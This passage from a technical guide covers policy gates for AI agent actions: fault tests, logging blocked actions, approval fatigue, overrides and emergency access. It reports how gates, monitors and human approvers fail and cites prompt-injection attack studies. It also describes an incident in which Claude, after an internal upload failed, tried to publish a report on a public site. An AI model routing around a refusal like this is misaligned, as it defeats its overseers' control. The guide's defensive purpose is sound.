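3. Remove the payment tool's record, then send a payment. Repeat the test with a missing policy. Affinidi's *OPA policies reference* describes a gateway that denies the affected requests until someone attaches a replacement policy or removes the reference to the old one. Test the case where someone removes the reference too, because that ends the refusals.

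4. Make the policy service time out. Delay its reply beyond the limit, for example by 12 seconds if the limit is 10. Then try a refused connection, an empty reply and a garbled one, because different code may handle each.

5. Corrupt a rule in a way that still lets it load. A missing bracket is a poor test because the engine will probably reject the file. Misspell a field in a prohibition instead, and send a payment that the prohibition should stop. Then correct the spelling and remove the field from the request.

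6. Send a call with an unknown tool name, then add a tool that has no hints. Try every route to the payment tool, including the last agent in a chain, a shell command and any older interface that still works.

7. After each fault, confirm that the payment is not on the list and that an alert has reached the person on duty. Don't rely on the gate's own log for either. A block without an alert can leave a supplier waiting for days, and an alert without a block arrives after the money has gone. Where the owner has deliberately chosen to fail open, the payment should go through and the alert should still arrive.

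8. Undo the faults and repeat step 2. Run the whole test again whenever the gate, its rules or a library it uses changes.

9. Between full tests, send one forbidden payment a day through the live gate, addressed to a test account that can't receive money. Have a separate program raise an alarm if the refusal doesn't arrive. One payment tests only one prohibition, so use a different prohibition each day. With 30 prohibitions, each gets a test every 30 days, so T is 30 days for a fault in a single rule and one day for a fault that disables the whole gate.

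## Logging and diagnosing a blocked action

A gate that passes all its tests will still block some work that people want done. Someone who finds an unpaid refund needs to know whether to change a rule, check a plugin or restart a server, and a log entry that contains only "refund blocked" doesn't help them decide.

### What to record for every decision

The gate should log every decision, including when it allows an action. Without records of allowed actions, nobody can calculate what share of actions the gate blocks or compare a blocked action with an earlier successful one. This is a sample record for the refund of order 48213, which needed an unregistered currency plugin.

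| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Block, Friday 16:05 |
| Proposed action | Pay refund to the original card |
| Order number | 48213, model output (inherited from the model that read the ticket) |
| Amount | No value yet, unknown (inherited from the currency plugin) |
| Currency plugin | Unknown (defaulted, no record found for this hash) |
| Payment tool | Version 3.2, fixed code (declared), irreversible (declared) |
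| Rule applied | Unknown input to an irreversible action: block |
| Reason | Component unknown |
| Evidence missing | What the plugin does, and whether its conversions are right |
| Dependents held | Email confirming the refund, closing the ticket |
| Capture | None, because no saved copy can reverse a payment |
| Owner and deadline | Developer on duty, Monday noon |

The log should record whether each label was declared, inherited or defaulted. A declared label is one that somebody recorded for this version of the component. An inherited label came from an input or a producer. A defaulted label is the worst value, which the gate filled in because it found no usable record. The amount and the plugin are both labeled unknown, but only the plugin needs investigating, because the amount inherited its label from the plugin.

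The payment amount is unset because the gate also blocked the conversion. The gate can still allow or block the payment because it has a record of which component would supply the amount.

The list of dependents helps keep a manual repair from causing a second error. If a clerk refunds the customer by hand on Saturday, somebody has to cancel the held payment, or the customer will get the money twice.

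### Forbidden, unknown, or unable to check

Logs often use one word, such as "denied", for three situations that need different repairs.

| Reason | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The action is forbidden | The refund would go to a card that the customer did not pay with | Change the request, or ask the rule's owner whether the rule is right |
| The component is unknown | Nobody has verified the currency plugin | Supply evidence about this version |
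| The check could not run | The label database timed out | Repair the database and run the check again |

Logging a temporary fault as a forbidden action, or the reverse, can lead to the wrong response. If the database is down and the log shows "not permitted", a manager may add an exception for refunds that remains after the database recovers. If the log records a forbidden payment as a temporary fault, the software may retry it all night.

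*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that distinguishes checks that return "false" from checks that produce an error. In simulated customer-service tasks, the gate stopped 1,702 calls. Of these, 1,613 broke a policy, 17 had arguments that didn't fit the tool's format, and 72 hit faults in the code connecting the gate to the simulated shop's systems. If the gate had reported only the total number of denials, someone could have spent days looking for the rule that blocked those 72 calls.

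*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) proposes separate codes for calls that current policy prohibits, calls with missing policy evidence, and calls for which the policy decision is unavailable. The first are refused, and the other two go to review. Review during an outage works only if the reviewer can judge the action without the broken service, and an outage may produce thousands of reviews at once. For most actions, it is better to repair the service first.

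Sometimes a faulty rule causes the block. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into gates, includes a rule that blocked an agent's tools until the customer had been identified. The rule also covered the two tools that look customers up by email or by name and postcode, so the agent could never identify anyone. The repair removed those two tools from the rule, and the repair log records the reason. Someone who read only "forbidden by policy" might have blamed the agent.

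### When the gate cannot tell what is wrong

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026), a paper on when an AI system may rely on a message, distinguishes between actions refused because a check failed and actions refused because their status is unresolved. Both refusals can be right, but the gate may report that something is wrong only when a check has failed.

In one example, an agent helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. Her picture and form have passed their checks, and she has confirmed the draft. She then edits the form, but no service records the edit. A gate that receives only the earlier results gets the same information whether or not she made the edit. It should refuse to mark the draft as ready, because that would be unacceptable if she had edited the form, but it has no basis for reporting that the draft has changed.

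Alglave and Cousot prove that a gate can soundly report a reason only if that reason holds in every situation that would produce the same observations. To settle Oma's case, the gate needs a new observation, such as a report from a service that tracks edits to the draft, because studying the old records for longer won't help.

For the blocked refund, the log entry should give the reason as "no record for this plugin", which is true and shows the developer what to fix. "Unsafe plugin" would be unsupported and might lead a developer to remove a good plugin. When evidence has gone out of date, the log entry should include both the evidence and the event that invalidated it, as Alglave and Cousot's rejection reasons do. For example, "form check of draft 1, invalidated by an edit at 14:20" is more useful than "expired".

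The gate has to return only one reason even when several apply. After Oma's edit, the next attempt to mark the draft as ready fails four of the gate's five checks. A log should list every failure, or the team will fix one and then run into the next. In a small test, any four of the five checks were enough to reject all five invalid cases. The cases were all synthetic, and none involved a live language model.

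### Runs that stop without giving a reason

A gate can record a reason only for the calls it receives. A stuck agent may keep making harmless calls until something else stops it.

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) reports a pilot study of this problem, with 47 runs on five test items. The agents had to answer questions that required connecting four facts from twenty paragraphs. All five configurations used the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, at temperature zero. Three of them added checks written in ordinary code, which could reject an answer and force a retry or a stop.

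| Configuration | Runs | Correct answers | Stopped without an answer | Cut off by the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Plain agent with a planner | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Checks, no planner | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks and a planner | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Checks, a planner and language-model judges | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

None of the 20 unverified runs ended in a refusal. Half stopped at the researchers' limit of 12 steps. The other half had no limit, and those agents kept calling the same tool until the provider cut them off. All 27 verified runs ended with an accepted answer or a recorded cause for stopping.

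The checks may not have caused the improvement, because the verified agents also had loop controls. One of these returned a stored result and a warning when an agent repeated an action, and that alone might have prevented the endless runs. The sample is also smaller than it looks. With checks and no planner, the second pass repeated the first exactly, so the eight correct answers in that setup come from only five items. Afoud and Wu made no statistical claims.

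The researchers designed the study to count confidently stated wrong answers. No configuration produced one, so they reported a null result and left that hypothesis untested.

A workflow should give every agent a step limit and log "step limit reached" as a separate outcome. Logging it as a refusal would wrongly imply that the gate had evaluated an action.

### Tracing a block back to its cause

The following procedure starts from the blocked action and works backwards. The refund serves as the example.

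1. Open the blocked action's record and read the reason. If a rule forbids the action, go to the rule's owner. If the check couldn't run, repair it and run it again. The refund's reason is an unknown component, so the search continues.

2. Follow the inherited labels back until they lead to a defaulted one. The payment got "unknown" from the amount, and the amount got it from the currency plugin, whose label is defaulted. If several paths lead to defaulted labels, list them all.

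3. Find out why the gate had no usable record. Perhaps nobody made one, the component has changed since, or someone registered it under another name. Here the register has no entry for the plugin, and the workflow's change history shows who added it. If there is an entry with a different hash, compare the two versions first, because a corrected spelling in a description needs less checking than new code.

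4. Supply the missing evidence for that component. For the refund, that is the developer's check of the plugin's code and conversions. Nobody should edit the label on the amount instead. That would release this one payment, and the next refund would stop at the same place.

5. Send only the held steps through the gate again. The conversion runs, and the payment goes to a person for approval. The workflow keeps the order number it already has, since a second run of the model might give a different one, but it reads the order itself again.

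6. Release the dependents once their own conditions hold. The email waits for the bank to confirm the payment, and the ticket closes last.

This procedure finds missing evidence, but it can't find a wrong value with an acceptable label. In one of Afoud and Wu's runs, the question involved a navigator who had explored the coast of a certain continent. The agent's first step correctly found a birthplace in Mexico. The second step named the wrong navigator, the third relied on that answer and returned James Cook, and the fourth searched until its budget ran out. Every intermediate answer passed its own checks because it was the right type and appeared in the source text. Afoud and Wu had designed a check on how the steps fitted together but hadn't built it.

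If the path contains no defaulted label, someone has to compare the values with their sources, starting from the earliest step. Starting from the last step would have led to James Cook, whose appearance was a result of the mistake, not its cause.

### What to tell the calling agent

Sankar and colleagues compared two replies to an agent's blocked call. One contained only a notice that the call had not run. The other included the broken rule and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange. The researchers tested each of five Qwen models on 278 simulated tasks with each reply.

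With the fuller reply, the number of blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, partly because agents repeated the same call less often. Agents also met the missing requirement and completed the action more often, in 9.1% of denied actions instead of 5.5% (48 cases instead of 34). Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance. The largest model did worse with hints, but it had never received a denial in most of the tasks that accounted for the drop.

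So a good explanation prevents wasted calls, but more than nine in ten denied actions still didn't go through, which was the right result for many of them. In *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer demands a cancellation that the policy doesn't allow. The gate blocks the call and returns the exact reason, and the agent explains the policy to the customer instead of retrying the call.

Other denials are easy to fix. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) sorts 246 denied calls by cause. The largest group, 85 calls, lacked verification or consent, which an agent can often get by looking something up or asking the customer. Of the 199 trials with at least one denial, 160 still completed the task.

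The reply should match the reason for the block. When an action is forbidden, the reply should include the rule in plain words and an instruction not to resend the call. When a component is unknown, the agent can't verify it, so the reply should identify who will, and the agent should continue with work that doesn't need the component. When the check couldn't run, the agent should wait for the gate to repeat it.

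A reason for blocking an action is useless if no change to the action could address it. In Afoud and Wu's study, a language-model judge rejected all five plans it saw, typically because a plan did not guarantee what a later search would find. No plan can guarantee that, so rewriting the plans did not help.

The agent also needs to distinguish calls that failed before they were sent from calls that failed afterward. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that lets the model retry after a rejected call or a network timeout. The system halts if a tool's result contradicts the tool's own description, as when a "cancelled" reservation is still active. Halting is sensible here, because the description is wrong and a retry won't fix it. But retrying after a timeout could pay a refund twice. LeanGuard is safer in this respect, because it keeps a record of any call with an unknown outcome and doesn't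 retry it automatically.

Even a retry after a clear failure may need new permission. In one case in *NOMOS*, a customer confirmed a flight booking, the booking failed because of a formatting error, and the agent quietly tried again. The gate blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the confirmation. The agent then passed the customer to a human colleague with a summary that named the rule behind the block.

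The gate's replies to an agent should leave out customers' details, exact spending limits and lists of approved accounts. The agent may have read a stranger's instructions, and it can pass on anything in those replies.

### Protecting the log and the people in it

An agent framework may record completed steps but lose refused ones. *Pollard* (Syed and Silaghi, 2026) describes a Python library that stores a run as a tree, with each step attached to the one before it. When the gate refuses a step, the library adds a "refusal node" containing the kind of action and a hash of its contents, then raises the error that stops the call. If it raised the error first, a crash before the node was added could leave no record of the attempt.

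Each step's identifier is a hash of its parent's identifier, the kind of step, the attempt number and the input. Two identical calls at different points in a run therefore get different identifiers. This helps with diagnosis, because a first attempt and a retry may have the same arguments but different causes. Syed and Silaghi also tested a cache that matched calls by their arguments alone, and it confused calls from different places 930 times.

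To reveal tampering, Pollard chains the entries together. In simplified form, the seal after entry i is

zᵢ = H(entryᵢ, zᵢ₋₁),

where H is a hash function. Changing, removing or reordering any entry changes the final seal. In tests, this method caught all 1,470 deliberate changes to the recorded content and raised no false alarms on 120 permitted edits. An administrator who can replace both the log and the seal can still cover up a change, so somebody outside that administrator's control has to hold a copy of the final seal.

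A seal on a log can't show that a call was never recorded. When Syed and Silaghi recorded only model calls, all 120 tool calls in the test were missing. Their evidence from live models is limited, because compatibility errors ended 128 of the 162 trials in the main test. To find missing calls, a team should compare its log with an independent list, such as the bank's record of payments.

The log also contains personal data, since a refund's arguments include a name, a card and a purchase. Storing only a hash of the arguments keeps this data out, but then nobody can read what the agent tried to do. A reasonable compromise is to keep the arguments in a separate store with restricted access and an expiry date, and put a reference and a hash in the log. If a customer asks for deletion, the team can erase the arguments, and the seal will still match because it covers only the hash.

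An ordinary hash doesn't hide short values. There are only 100,000 possible refunds from $0.01 to $1,000.00, so a computer can hash them all almost instantly and find the match. A keyed hash prevents this, as long as people who can read the log don't have the secret key.

If a language model summarises the log, a prompt injection in a blocked call could steer the summary, so the model should see only the fields the gate itself wrote.

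### Measures that show trouble early

Four measures can show whether the default is working. A sudden fall in any of them deserves as much attention as a rise, because a broken gate can cause a fall that looks like an improvement.

| Measure | A rise suggests | A sudden fall suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labels that are defaulted | New components without records, a supplier's update that changed many hashes, or a register that the gate can't reach | New evidence, or someone who labelled everything "safe" in bulk |
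| Blocks per 1,000 calls to each component | A new version, a faulty rule or an attack | A repair, a rule that no longer matches, or calls that bypass the gate |
| Age of the oldest unknown component | Nobody owns the verification work | Finished checks, or someone who deleted the entry |
| Blocks with no recorded reason | Crashing checks, or new code that doesn't write a reason | A repair, or a new catch-all reason such as "other" |

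A second figure often shows which explanation is right. For example, if the share of defaulted labels falls because people have verified components, the number of evidence records should rise at the same time.

The average age of unknown components can be misleading. If ten components have been unknown for 30 days and the team adds 20 new unknown ones, the average age drops to 10 days while the backlog triples. The age of the oldest unknown component doesn't drop when new ones are added.

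A period without blocks is more suspicious the more often the gate normally blocks something. If blocks occur independently at an average rate of λ a day, the probability of none in t days is e^(−λt), which falls to 1% when λt is about 4.6. For a gate that usually blocks five actions a day, one day without a block is a warning. For a gate that usually blocks one action a week, a gap must last about 32 days to be as unlikely as that 1% threshold. Real blocks tend to come in clusters, for example after a bad release, so long gaps are more common than the formula predicts. An unusually long gap is a reason to send an extra forbidden test payment straight away.

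## Handling approvals and exceptions

A working gate gives little protection if people stop reading its requests or bypass it. A clerk who has approved forty routine refunds may approve the next one without checking the order number. A developer may switch the gate off to finish a job, and a manager may label a plugin "fixed code" to avoid the approval prompts. The log still looks normal after the clerk's approval or the manager's relabelling.

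### When people stop reading

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. These rates don't prove that people approve without reading, because if one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful reviewer will still approve 99.9% of all prompts.

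Anthropic's controlled test is better evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, so people protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing the prompts with its own automated reviewer.

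Other, weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on about 40,000 plays of a browser game, which is a poor guide to real work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of file problems involving agents and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, actions went ahead under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

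*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or deadlines, not growing trust. A gate should therefore never relax a rule just because people keep approving the same request.

Many people avoid approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. About half of active command-line users have written a standing rule that allows some shell commands, and many of these rules allow any Python program. Allowing any Python program permits almost anything, because the agent can write the program. Anthropic's automatic mode ignores these broad rules, and a workflow gate should reject them too.

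### How many approvals a gate would request

Waghmare and Sufi give some idea of the burden by applying several rules to 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An attacker had planted instructions in 949 of the runs. The attack succeeded in 47 of those, and the researchers could link 29 of the successes to a particular action.

| Rule | Approvals requested in 1,209 ordinary runs | Attack actions held for approval, out of 29 |
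|---|---|---|
| Simple severity rule | 1,087 | 9 |
| Simple read/write rule | 1,895 | 18 |
| Reversibility Classes | 1,904 | 29 |
| Reversibility Classes, with web reads treated as ordinary reads | 1,891 | 18 |

Fetching a web page can send data out, because an agent can put a password in the address it requests. Waghmare and Sufi's gate therefore holds a web request if the session has already read data and nobody has approved the destination. When they treated web reads as ordinary reads, the gate's entire gain over the read/write rule disappeared.

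There were only nine extra approvals in 1,209 runs, but the change varied by type of task. All 11 extra attack actions came from simulated Slack tasks, where approvals in ordinary runs rose from 34 to 47. In the airline, retail and telecom tasks, which made up most of the ordinary runs, the two rules requested the same number of approvals.

The total is also high under either rule. The gate would have stopped more than a fifth of the calls in ordinary runs, and only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without a prompt.

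The runs had already happened and nobody answered these requests, so the replay can't show what people would have approved or what the agent would have done after a refusal. If approvers caught attacks at the 13.6% rate from Anthropic's test, holding all 29 actions would have stopped about four of them.

Irreversible actions may be much rarer than approval prompts. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified nearly a million tool calls made by Anthropic's customers. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Almost half of the calls were for software engineering, so a payments team would probably see a different mix of actions.

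At that rate, a gate that asked for approval only for irreversible actions would interrupt people about 8 times in 1,000 calls. The replayed gate would have interrupted them 217 times, partly because it also stopped actions that were compensable or hard to recover.

### How much work can go ahead without a person

Eisenach and colleagues measured how much L3M, Amazon's system for running agents, could do with only the tools that need no review. They gave Claude Opus 5 three attempts at each of 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems. L3M solved 41.7% of the tasks at least once with a shell and no review, and 27.0% with only tools whose effects it could undo or limit in advance.

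The paper describes this as about two thirds of the work. By individual attempts, the share was closer to half, with 18 successes compared with 34. Claude Code with its permission checks bypassed solved 59.5%, so L3M, which Eisenach and colleagues had not yet tuned, performed worse partly for reasons unrelated to approval.

In a second test, another model reviewed every shell command, which made up about a quarter of all tool calls. About 90% of these commands ended with a "safe" verdict. The agent switched to a tool that needed no review in about 6% of cases and withdrew the command in another 2%. The two models failed to agree on 2.4%, so about 0.6% of all tool calls would have reached a person. No person took part in the test, and L3M used an answer set in advance instead.

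Review increased model calls per attempt by about 85% and tokens by about 50%, and it delayed each reviewed command by a median of 8.6 seconds. It made no clear difference to the number of tasks solved. But Terminal-Bench measures whether tasks are completed, not whether harm is prevented, so these results don't show whether the verdicts were right.

In Anthropic's test of its automated reviewer, the reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands shown to the testers, or 89%. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had asked for, it missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting the project's shared history.

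These results are a serious objection to relying on a tired person to approve commands at the end of the process. The testers refused only six commands that the automated reviewer allowed, so adding their refusals would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

It is better to have a model block actions first, then send a person the few irreversible ones that remain, with enough information to judge them. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

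### What the approver must see

Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then requests permission to send it to the auditor. The tool, recipient and filename are acceptable, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw rows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of presenting such requests to 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions in total.

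| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, linked to the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

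Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The added benefit of linking the facts is uncertain. After adjustment, linking reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the linked facts or the log.

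Half of the requests in this study were unsafe, which probably kept people more alert than they would be at work. Even then, people using the best display approved almost one unsafe request in four. Reviewing 100 requests with that display took about 55 minutes, twice as long as with the short description, so a team has time for good prompts only if there are few of them.

For each request, the approver should see:

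- the user's original instruction, word for word;
- the exact tool, amount, recipient and attachment, taken from the gate's records and not from the agent's summary;
- one sentence that gives the combined effect, such as "This sends a file made from raw invoice rows to the auditor";
- whether anyone can undo the action, who would do it, and by when;
- the label that caused the stop, with links to the evidence and a note of anything missing.

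An approval must cover only what the person saw. In many software projects, `npm run build` runs whatever instructions a project file contains, and the agent may have just edited that file. L3M handles a similar case by having a person approve a build file together with the scripts it calls. It stores a hash of their contents, so any edit cancels the approval.

A refusal needs a stated scope too, because an agent may try to reach the same result another way. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. An approver should be able to forbid a result ("don't send this report outside the company") as well as refuse a single call.

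A team can test its approvers by occasionally sending them a request that they should refuse but that would do no harm if approved. If they approve most of these requests, the approval prompts are not protecting anything.

### Fewer prompts without a weaker default

Suppose, with invented figures, that a shop's gate requests 100 approvals a week. A different remedy suits each group of requests.

| Requests a week | Remedy | Requests left | Main risk |
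|---|---|---|---|
| 45 changes to customer records that use an unverified address checker | Verify the checker | 0 | A new version brings the prompts back |
| 15 file deletions proposed by a model | Move the files to a folder that keeps them for 30 days | 0 | Nobody notices a mistake in time |
| 30 store credits proposed by a model | Allow up to $200 a week in total | About 10 | Small mistakes add up to the limit |
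| 10 emails to customers | Present them in two batches | 10, in two sittings | A bad email goes unnoticed among good ones |

Teams should usually start by verifying the component whose calls are blocked most often, because one check clears many later calls and adds evidence about the component. Some approval prompts will remain, because even a thoroughly tested model is non-deterministic, so a person must still approve any irreversible action based on its output.

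A reversible alternative replaces the action with one that can be undone, such as moving files to a 30-day folder instead of deleting them, or saving an email as a draft instead of sending it. The gate must also block the original tool, or the agent can still delete the files directly.

A spending limit suits compensable actions, but it has to apply to the total. With only a $100 limit on each credit, an agent could issue 200 credits of $99 and spend $19,800. The gate should reserve the money before each call so that two simultaneous calls can't both use the last $20. It should also count a credit with an unknown outcome as spent.

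Batching approval requests reduces interruptions, but the approver still has to decide on each item. The items in a batch should share one action and one reason, and the approver should be able to refuse any of them separately. Reviewing a whole plan before work starts may hold people's attention better. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, though they may reject many plans because they want a different approach rather than because they have spotted a danger.

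Standing rules are a less reliable remedy. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three permission systems in a study of 113 people with no professional software background. Participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Some approved or rejected each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

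The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for each action. People had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision. When the prompts appeared, they approved most of the excessive actions, including 133 of the 148 that went through. Yan compared whole systems, so the results don't show which feature caused the difference. They are still a good reason to count bad approvals as well as prompts when judging any of these remedies.

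### Granting an override

Sometimes work can't wait for verification. An override lets a component run as deterministic or reversible without enough evidence that it is, so an override needs stricter handling than a single approval.

1. Separate the request from the decision. The person whose work is blocked can ask for an override, but the owner of the action, who will answer for any loss, should grant it. If they are the same person, somebody else must decide. An agent may never grant one. L3M applies a similar rule, under which nobody who can write an effect may also authorise it.

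2. Name one component, one version and one setting. "The currency plugin" is too broad, because it would cover next month's release and every workflow that uses it.

3. State which evidence is missing, why the work can't wait, and the largest possible loss. Annoyance at the prompts is a reason to verify the component, not to override its label.

4. Require more evidence to lower a class than to raise it. Anyone should be able to raise a class immediately on suspicion. Lowering one needs a passed recovery test and a second person's agreement. A capture can justify a lower class for an edit to a private file, but Waghmare and Sufi's rules don't let it cover payments, changes to access or any automation that the edit triggers.

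5. Set an expiry date and a maximum number of uses. When either runs out, or the version changes, the default should return without anyone having to act.

6. Keep the original label in the register beside the override, and put the override's reference number in the log entry for every decision that used it. If the override proves to be a mistake, the team can then find every affected action.

7. Count renewals. A third renewal means that the team should verify the component or remove it.

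An override for a currency plugin might read: "Treat version 1.4 as deterministic and free of side effects for refunds of up to $50. This override expires on Friday at 17:00 or after 20 uses, whichever comes first. Conversions from yen have not been tested. The head of payments approved this override." These limits cap the refunds at $1,000 in total. The plugin could still do other harm, such as copying customers' details, so someone should block its network access before the override takes effect.

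### Why nobody can override a disclosure

Anyone who lowers an action's reversibility class is claiming that someone can repair its effects. No evidence can support that claim when the action discloses information. Deleting an email doesn't make a stranger forget the bank details in it, and the harm has no known limit because the stranger may already have passed them on.

An owner can change the action so that it no longer discloses anything, for example by saving the email as a draft or sending it to a colleague who already has access to the details. Otherwise, a person can approve the email, which stays classified as irreversible. Approval takes only a moment if the email contains just the shop's opening hours.

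### Emergency access and its later review

Suppose a company has to send its payroll file to the bank by 17:00, and the label database fails at 16:10. The gate blocks the payment because it can't look up any labels. Waiting would leave the staff unpaid, but switching off the gate would release every other blocked action.

Emergency access should let a named person run one stated action for a short time, such as 30 minutes. It should never let an agent act alone. The person should still check the payment, because it is irreversible even in an emergency. They can compare the total and account numbers with last month's file and look into every difference. A second person should always receive an alert and, if available, confirm the result.

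Like the route for shutdowns and repairs, emergency access can't depend on the systems that have failed, so the team should store its credentials and log outside those systems. The credentials should expire automatically, because otherwise people can start using emergency access routinely to avoid prompts.

Someone who didn't use the emergency access should review how it was used by the end of the next working day. The reviewer should check the emergency log against the bank's list of payments and look for anything outside the stated purpose. Temporary permissions must be removed and changed settings restored. Any value produced without a working check should keep the label "unknown" until someone verifies it.

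The reviewer should also decide whether the emergency was genuine and what would prevent another. If the same fault leads to emergency access twice, the team should repair the fault or give the affected action its own tested fallback. People who use emergency access in good faith should be able to report it without fear of punishment, or they may hide it or wait too long to act. Using it without declaring it, or to avoid an ordinary refusal, should count as a security incident.
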